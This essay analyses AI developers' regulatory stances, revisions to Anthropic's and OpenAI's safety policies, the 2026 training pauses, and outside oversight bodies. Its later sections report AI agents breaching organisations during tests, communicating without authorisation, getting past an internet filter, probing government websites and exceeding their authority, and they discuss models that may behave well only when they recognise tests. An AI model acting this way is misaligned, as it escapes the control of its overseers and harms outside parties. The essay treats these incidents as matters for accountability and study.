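| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws (2025) | All or most state rules on AI | Opposed a moratorium on state laws | Asked for relief from state laws |

SB 1047 fits poorly with the second charge, that large companies seek regulation to protect themselves from competition. Many startups and investors said the bill would crush small companies and entrench large ones, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, although his company xAI was a newcomer at the time. Large companies that wanted protection from competition should have welcomed the bill, unless they expected it to burden them more than their rivals.

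OpenAI's requests in 2025 fit the first charge more closely than anything else in this record. In March it asked the White House for relief from state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In August it suggested to Governor Newsom that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The second option would have let a voluntary agreement replace a duty that the state could enforce. OpenAI reasonably argued that complying with fifty different state laws would be wasteful, but a single national law, which did not exist, would also have solved that problem.

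Amodei campaigned against the moratorium on state laws that Republicans proposed in 2025, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), set out five principles for a federal law:

- developers assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it;
- government agencies, or outsiders they license, test and audit the models;
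- developers admit embedded evaluators;
- developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors;
- the authorities can stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says these rules would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm their carelessness caused. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for these terms, particularly the last two principles, which could delay its own models.

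There are two reasons for caution. First, Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants in law. Amodei can fairly say that a company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage, while a law would make everyone wait. Second, Anthropic risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Republicans controlled Congress when the essay appeared. The essay's timing doesn't settle much either. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public earlier that month, and its shares rose 5 per cent on the day the essay appeared, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Investors may have liked the essay, or the rise may have reflected the usual volatility of newly listed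 shares.

Some of Amodei's other requests fit the second charge better. He wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers, and tighter controls on chip exports to China. Either measure would slow companies trying to catch up with Anthropic. Both also have a security purpose, since distillation can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards.

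Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with the weaknesses that Desai found in the accord. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That benefit might encourage companies to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed registering AI auditors with the state and setting rules for their conduct. It addressed auditors' independence more directly and offered developers no defence against lawsuits. A company that wants audits to find problems should therefore prefer AB 1405 to SB 813, which better suits one that mainly wants the certificate.

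### Whether revenue thresholds protect small firms

Anthropic's main answer to the second charge is that the laws it supports spare small companies. Lawfare reports that Amodei argues Anthropic has tried to limit the burden on smaller firms, citing SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. In the example of a law that costs $5 million a year, such a threshold exempts the company that would have lost 10 per cent of its revenue, and the companies still covered lose at most 1 per cent.

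Startups dispute that the thresholds spare them, as Lawfare also notes. Large customers might demand the same documents from small suppliers that the law requires from large ones, or investors might want a young company to prepare to comply before it reaches the threshold. These costs could be real, but they are much smaller than the cost of training a frontier model, which already keeps almost everyone out, so the law can exclude few additional competitors. Companies just above the threshold are the most likely to be burdened, and legislators could help them by phasing in the duties.

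### What would confirm either charge

If a company cites its own pledge as a reason to vote against a bill, that is evidence that companies use voluntary pledges to delay regulation. The evidence is much stronger if the company weakens the pledge after the bill fails. The best evidence that incumbents use regulation to hold back smaller competitors would be a company lobbying against exemptions for small firms, or supporting an expensive requirement that its own safety staff consider useless. Internal documents could settle either question, and the FTC and California's attorney general both have the power to demand them.

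Much of the evidence critics cite is consistent with delaying regulation, protecting incumbents or sincerely caring about safety. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised Trump's June 2026 executive order on the voluntary review of new models. They may have hoped that voluntary review would be enough, expected it to become a licence that only they could get, or thought it was a good idea. A company with any of these motives could also lead the market, prepare to sell shares and hire lobbyists. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found some readers who took Amodei's September essay for marketing and others who thought it asked for far too little. Neither reading could be confirmed from the essay's text alone.

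The new Congress may provide better evidence, because from January 2027 a federal bill will have a more realistic chance of passing, though the president might veto it. Anthropic will have to say whether it supports a bill that includes the 60-day wait, keeps companies liable and leaves the states free to go further. OpenAI will have to say whether it still wants relief from state laws, and what binding rules it would accept in return. If either company then finds the details unworkable, it should be able to name the clause and propose another that restricts it just as much.

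## When a changed policy is a correction and when it is a retreat

A company that asks for a different clause in a bill may have found a real flaw in the old one, or may just dislike its requirements. The same doubt arises when a company changes its own safety policy, which it can do without persuading a legislature. It may revise the policy because critics have shown that it was wrong or because following it has become inconvenient, and it can announce either revision in much the same words.

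In October 2024, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to require testing its models every six months instead of every three. It voluntarily disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and argued that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Still, a company that doubles a deadline after missing it seems to be excusing itself. The longer interval alone doesn't show whether the change was a correction or a retreat.

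### Four questions about any change

Four questions help to tell a correction from a retreat:

- What prompted the change?
- Whom does it benefit?
- Did the institution give its reasons at the time?
- Can outsiders still compare the old standard with the new one?

A policy change looks more like a retreat if it comes just as the old rule was about to burden the company. The timing isn't proof, because people often discover that a rule is badly designed only when they first have to follow it. It helps to know whether anyone had pointed out the flaw earlier.

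A change that eases a company's duties also needs better reasons than one that adds to them. But a rule can be too strict, so an honest company will sometimes loosen one. One loosened rule is therefore weak evidence of retreat, though several in a row are strong evidence. Suppose 40% of an honest company's revisions favour the company, compared with 90% for a company in retreat. One favourable revision should then multiply an outsider's odds that the company is retreating by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Four in a row should multiply them by 2.25⁴, or about 26, if each revision is independent of the others.

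The reasons a company gives when it changes a policy are more credible than those it gives after a complaint, because it doesn't yet know which explanation the public will accept. Giving reasons early also lets people check later whether the company's predictions came true.

A developer that redefines a capability threshold could say whether its next model would have crossed the old one, because keeping the old document online is not enough for readers to compare the two policies. A statistics office that changes how it measures unemployment may similarly publish the old and new figures side by side for a while, so that nobody mistakes the new method for a change in the economy.

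The October 2024 change does well on reasons and comparison, but badly on what prompted it and whom it benefited. A sensible change to a burdensome rule would probably have similar results.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic replaced almost the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. ASL-3, the level in force for Anthropic's strongest models, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and measures against the theft of model weights. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table draws on that text and on the comparison by Williams and Freund.

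| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied pledge to stop if safeguards couldn't keep risk acceptable | Dropped, apart from delays that depend on what competitors do |
| Existing safeguards | ASL-3 | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required once models became capable enough | A recommendation for the industry |
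| Next threshold for automated research | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on overall risk, covering some internal models too |
| Plans | Required safeguards for two levels ahead, loosely defined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
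| Outside review | Expert input on the company's assessments | A published review, required only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models |

Besides requiring a delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead, version 3.0 requires one if Anthropic can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained but every competitor with a highly capable model can. That requirement no longer applies if even one of those competitors can't make the argument. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not a delay.

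Anthropic dropped its old threshold for automated research at a convenient time, when it rewrote its policy on 24 February. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. But after the rewrite, it no longer had to say whether a model had crossed the threshold.

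### The exception in the old policy

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But Williams and Freund trace an exception back to the first version, from 2023, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

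The 2024 version made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. With several companies racing to build similar models, one of them was likely to trigger the exception eventually.

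The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. A company is safety-washing if it lets people think its commitments are more binding than they are. If Anthropic did this, the fault lay in how it presented the old policy, and version 3.0 partly corrected it.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it at length the day it appeared. He argued that a careful company that stops alone mostly hands the lead to less careful ones. He also thought some of the old targets were out of reach. Anthropic expected that its models might pass the most demanding thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to secure the models against state-backed attackers by then without a pause, perhaps for years, or limits that would have much the same effect.

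A pause might not have persuaded anyone else to act, either. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected companies to spend a long time in this uncertainty, where a developer that stopped work would look alarmist.

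His most interesting argument is that the old policy distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop, everyone involved had a strong reason to find that it hadn't. He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think Anthropic's decisions had been unreasonable.

Some independent evidence supports this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate its research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance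 below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent.

Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone. But it noted that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and that the survey's wording might also have encouraged low answers.

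Anthropic ran this survey under the old policy and used it again in the first Risk Report under the new one. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of use, no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

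### A broken promise or a more honest one

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI but give their own views, at first reacted rather negatively because they feared that Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pledge. They became more favourable after studying the details. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception later, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They prefer the last option because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added.

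Their argument is good, but it leaves out narrower pledges. For example, Anthropic could have promised to stop for a month and use the time to publish its evidence and brief the government. It would have lost a month's progress but kept a way to show that it took its own warning seriously. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

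Other critics were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Another critic recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had told him the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. This complaint can be right even if the new policy is better, since someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge has still lost something.

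Karnofsky took responsibility for much of the change and accepted that Anthropic had given too strong an impression of its commitment. He wanted people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. That approach seems right for a rule about how often to run tests. It is less convincing for a pledge to pause, which is useful mainly when the company has come to think that pausing is a bad idea.

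The answers to the four questions are mixed for version 3.0. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so Anthropic didn't invent its reasons when the old threshold became awkward in February. But he also acknowledged how burdensome the old rules would soon have been. The change mainly benefits Anthropic, which may now continue where it had implied it would stop. The company explained most of the changes promptly and in unusual detail, but Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks from the policy, or of references to cyber operations, which the company had only been assessing. Five months later, Anthropic's most embarrassing incidents were in cybersecurity.

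Anthropic retreated on pausing and said so. This is better than the unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found at other developers, but explaining a retreat doesn't make it a correction. The Risk Reports are more plausibly a correction, if they let the company describe a danger frankly without triggering an automatic penalty.

### Whether Anthropic kept its new promises

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy and its second, which corrected the first, on 14 August 2026, just within the six-month limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company had discovered its biological weapons filters didn't work on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people, many of whom had gone through little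 screening.

One of the safeguards that version 3.0 promised to maintain was therefore missing from part of Anthropic's operations on the day the policy took effect. This is decoupling as Meyer and Rowan described it. Anthropic used another model to search the old conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that the company couldn't attribute to its own teams or to deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

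This supports Karnofsky's argument, since a company that had to pause after a worse rating would have found it harder to publish the correction. But the company also gave up little by making the admission, because the policy attached no consequence to the new rating.

The August report also included a review by one of Anthropic's models, which had access to internal documents. The model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them deserved more attention than it had time to give, but it published the report without making the corresponding changes. Publishing criticism without acting on it comes close to performative humility, but it at least lets outsiders see what Anthropic left undone and look for it in the next report.

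At first, Anthropic got more outside review than the policy required. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then the section on automated research, though neither review was required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but hadn't, as Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should request one next time at the latest. SecureBio has since begun to review one chapter.

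The roadmap gives outsiders the most to check, because Anthropic logs each change and keeps the earlier goals online. Its record up to 19 October is mixed:

- It finished one goal early. An automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons.
- It moved one deadline from 15 May to 30 September, ten days before it was due, to put staff on broader security improvements. The project was to build a prototype of a highly secure research environment. In October the company said it had "broadly achieved" this, though it hadn't focused on physical security.
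- It retired a goal on checking that its models follow their published principles. It had tested its arguments less extensively than planned, and had stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing new.
- It set new deadlines of 15 December for a policy proposal on embedded evaluators and 15 January for one on the pace of AI development. It may meet the January deadline by explaining why it has decided against a proposal.

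Anthropic had said it would try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them. Moving the deadline seems consistent with that, since the company gave its reason before the date had passed. Retiring the goal is more doubtful. It was sensible to drop a useless check, but that doesn't explain why the company also dropped the part of the goal it had started but not finished.

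### The four versions that followed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July. Some tightened the policy by giving the Trust its powers over outside review in April and, since July, requiring the company to disclose every redaction in a public report. Others loosened it, and Anthropic, which used to promise to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, now only has to show them to 200 employees. It says a growing company needs to protect its most sensitive information. That is plausible, but fewer people can now notice if the public version misleads.

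The change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is the hardest to judge. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable group build weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since 26 May, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which requires more capability, although the harm now only has to be comparable to COVID-19. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant groups but don't meet the new threshold.

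This makes it reasonable to ask whether the models would have crossed the old line. Anthropic said it moved the line to "better track the threat model of concern", but that explanation is too brief to settle the question. The immediate stakes were modest, because crossing the line would have required Anthropic to extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers, not to stop. Of the changes since February, this one looks most like a retreat. But across the four versions, some changes tighten the policy and others loosen it, which would be unlikely if the company were steadily retreating.

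### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

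This clause is better than Anthropic's old footnote in one respect, because OpenAI would break its own rule if it used the exception without announcing it publicly. The announcement would give outsiders a date and a reason to examine. The clause is weaker in how it compares OpenAI with its rivals. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The least careful developer would then influence how careful OpenAI has to be, and OpenAI would decide whether the drop mattered.

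Both companies' exceptions also make it hard to say what prompted a change. A company that wants to loosen its safeguards anyway can usually find a rival with weaker ones. OpenAI's clause would be more convincing if it required the company to restore its safeguards once the rival improved.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to respond to accidents. OpenAI's was the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Both companies then stopped some of their work, including parts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

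| Company | What it stopped | Length or date | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The training; its largest planned run also started again on 28 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | By 25 September | Nothing until it was confident of additional safeguards |
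| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved by 28 September | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, described on 31 August | Most reinforcement learning; some environments stayed closed |

OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported the September pause. It is unclear whether OpenAI had fully lifted it by December. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

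Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some training environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until it had better monitoring software. It had also extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. In November it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News.

As far as is known, OpenAI lost two weeks of one kind of training, its largest run was delayed for longer, and it lost a release planned for October. Even so, it began releasing Astra in early September, less than three weeks after announcing the first pause. Karnofsky's warning about falling behind concerned pauses that might last years, and it remains plausible for those. But a leading developer can evidently stop part of its work for two weeks and remain one, which strengthens the case for the short,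 fixed pause that Anthropic might have promised.

The pauses benefited the public more directly than the companies, though OpenAI also had investigations and customers to think about. It gave its reasons at the time, but accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, relying on OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press connected it with summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. The main weakness is that "additional safeguards" gives outsiders no standard to compare with the old one, so if OpenAI resumes training, they will not know what satisfied the company.

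OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened at Hugging Face. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. The reports gave critics specific facts to cite. OpenAI's report acknowledged that an internal team had seen the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated the matter. Representative Greg Casar cited this in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. He asked who was responsible for reading the network logs, and repeated his unanswered question of 10 August about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in Anthropic's own tests before 23 July.

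Casar's question matters for judging how quickly a company discloses an incident. If nobody noticed Anthropic's breaches until July, the company disclosed them fairly fast, but its monitoring was poor. If someone noticed in April, the company stayed silent for three months, which is worse than poor monitoring. Companies could settle this by publishing two dates for every incident: when an employee first saw a sign of it and when the company told the people affected.

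### Accidents and critics

Outsiders can learn little from most of these pauses about whether a company listens to critics. After a public accident, even a company that ignores its critics has good reason to act, because it faces lawsuits, investigations and perhaps another accident. Criticism is a harder test because the company has to act on an argument, often before any harm has occurred and when doing nothing would cost it less.

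Criticism clearly led OpenAI to change its exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to their shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that made this harder to believe. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

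The agreements hadn't caused a visible accident, and OpenAI gave up a means of keeping critics quiet. Because Vox had published the old terms, anyone could compare them with the new ones. OpenAI's explanation was the weakest part of the change, but former employees became freer to speak whether or not Altman's account was true. In its policy, Anthropic now also promises not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns.

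Anthropic has made smaller changes in response to criticism. After it published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out that the threshold for automated research could mean either that AI progress had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it meant the speed of progress, and credited the readers. It also clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require a pause. METR's review had a similar effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its claim about the survey, and prepared a second version of the review on that assumption.

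Anthropic gave up little in either case. METR's more serious complaint was that Anthropic's argument left out how far AI could speed up research before automating it completely. In July, Anthropic specified that a dramatic speed-up from AI wouldn't count toward its threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to cancel it out. The company explained this choice and may be right that only the overall pace matters for that threshold, but the change does little to address METR's complaint.

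METR got more of what it wanted on the terms of its own work. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the power to veto publication of the whole review, but it didn't do so or remove anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information, and it got roughly that as an embedded evaluator in October. METR had asked for this before the summer's accidents became public, but Anthropic agreed only afterwards, so the criticism and the accidents probably both played a part.

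## Institutions that must answer their critics in public

METR can publish its criticism of Anthropic, but readers can't tell from this what Anthropic will do about it. Some institutions have a duty to reply. They may reject advice, but they must answer it in public, usually by a deadline and with reasons. Their advisers still have no power over the decision, but they are harder to ignore quietly.

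### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't write rules, fine anyone or ground an aircraft, as regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, and the NTSB also had ties to that department when it started work in 1967. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975 because an investigator may find that the regulator's own rules or inspections contributed to a crash.

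After an investigation, the NTSB sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat. In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* explains that a lock ring was missing from the tail, so part of the controls unscrewed in flight. Investigators also found that maintenance practices and documentation could let such an error go unnoticed. The NTSB wrote to the FAA, Canada's aviation regulator and the manufacturer.

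US law requires the government, but not the manufacturer, to answer recommendations. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each one in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department intends to adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, with a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the department must also report on recommendations it has refused or not yet carried out, and explain any missed deadlines.

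The NTSB then records in a public database whether each recommendation is open or closed and whether it finds the response acceptable. If the FAA thinks it has done enough and the NTSB disagrees, anyone can look up the disagreement.

By January 2007 the NTSB had issued more than 12,100 recommendations, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007). Recipients had implemented 82 per cent of them and 989 were still open, which leaves roughly 1,200 that the NTSB had closed without getting what it wanted. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*, the acceptance rate stays between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent from 1988 to 2008. These figures are probably running totals, in which a bad year would hardly show, since the one for 2006 matches AIN's figure for the whole period since 1967. About a decade later the trade magazine ISHN put the share at more than 80 per cent, out of more than 14,900 recommendations.

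Under the 90-day limit, the NTSB gets a prompt answer, but its recommendations can take years to be accepted and carried out. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes hundreds that go unresolved for years while agencies debate whether the safety benefits justify the cost. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, an NTSB member said that several hundred aviation recommendations were open. In December 1996, five months after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, the NTSB asked for measures to keep the vapour in such tanks from igniting. The FAA did not issue its main rule on this until 2008.

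### Inquiries whose recommendations nobody tracks

British public inquiries have stronger powers to obtain evidence than most advisers. Ministers set them up after disasters and scandals, and the chair of a statutory inquiry can compel witnesses to testify and hand over documents. But a House of Lords committee concluded in September 2024 that inquiries too often fail, "chiefly because when they report there is no obligation on government to act". Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations* quotes the committee's complaint that ministers don't have to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

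Ministers also often failed to carry out recommendations they had accepted, which the committee called "inexcusable" (Solicitors Journal, *Public inquiries under scrutiny*). Successive governments had likewise largely failed to act on a 2014 Lords report on inquiries. One of the committee's main proposals was a new parliamentary committee to monitor what happens to each inquiry's recommendations (UK Parliament, *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries*, 2024).

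The government replied in February 2025. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) counted six of the nine recommendations as accepted. The committee's chair, Lord Norton, said the government had agreed with all the "principal" ones (UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025)). The acceptance rate therefore depends on which recommendations one counts. In June, 2 Hare Court still described implementation as unresolved.

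A duty to reply wouldn't have been enough to fix this, as an earlier British case shows. In 2009, six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to clarify its building guidance on how fire spreads over outside walls. The law required an answer within 56 days, and the minister replied within weeks, promising new guidance by 2016–17. The new guidance still hadn't appeared in June 2017, when fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. A group of MPs had kept asking about the delay, but no official body was responsible for recording whether the minister kept his promise.

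### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. The board began work in 2020 with academics, journalists and other public figures as members. Dawn explains that the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, while its recommendations about Meta's general rules are advisory. Meta has promised to answer the recommendations publicly within 60 days.

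The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that 74 per cent of the 317 recommendations the board had made by then "are implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". A recommendation in progress may never be finished, and one that describes existing work hasn't changed anything. Without separate figures for the three categories, readers can't tell from the 74 per cent how often the board changed Meta's conduct.

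Some of Meta's policy changes are easy to trace to its Oversight Board. In February 2024, after a case about an altered video of President Biden, the board called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content.

Meta publishes progress notes on individual Oversight Board recommendations and had responded to 326 of them by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The notes have become less convenient to follow. Meta (2025) says it and the board agreed to replace quarterly reports with twice-yearly ones. Meta also sometimes tracks similar recommendations under one entry, which avoids repetition but makes it harder for outsiders to count them.

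Meta's Oversight Board depends on the company for information and money. In 2021 the board said that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Board members learned how large the system was after a whistleblower gave documents to the press. Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The company can't easily take this money back, but it can decide not to give more.

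Meta made its largest recent rule change without first asking its Oversight Board for a formal opinion. On 7 January 2025 the company announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, rely on notes written by users instead, and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights. Meta had to answer that criticism, but the new rules had already been in force for three months. Meta must reply to the board's recommendations, but it is free to act before the board makes any. In its five-year review in December 2025, the board admitted to frustrations.

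### Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

AI developers have no comparable legal duty to answer their reviewers, but Anthropic has let METR, a reviewer it chose, publish disagreements with its risk reports. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Developers do, however, give it free access to their models.

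The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic replied publicly that it largely agreed with METR and an internal review team, though it didn't endorse every concern, and that it had listed possible improvements in an appendix. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to the NTSB in much the same way, but Anthropic was not required to reply.

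METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows in more detail what a review can change. METR received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February and asked about more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated, ideally in testable form, what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR published its reviews of both versions and told readers to rely on the review of the original, so Anthropic could improve its report without hiding the earlier flaws.

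METR's larger doubts remained. It thought the model might behave well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests, and it distrusted the same staff survey that it later criticised in the February Risk Report. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

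METR's access let it disclose facts that weren't in the public report. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR also assessed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. It thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. Anthropic could have vetoed this review too, but only had METR reword one minor point.

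The reviews in November 2026 tested the arrangement much harder. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

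METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) put it, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

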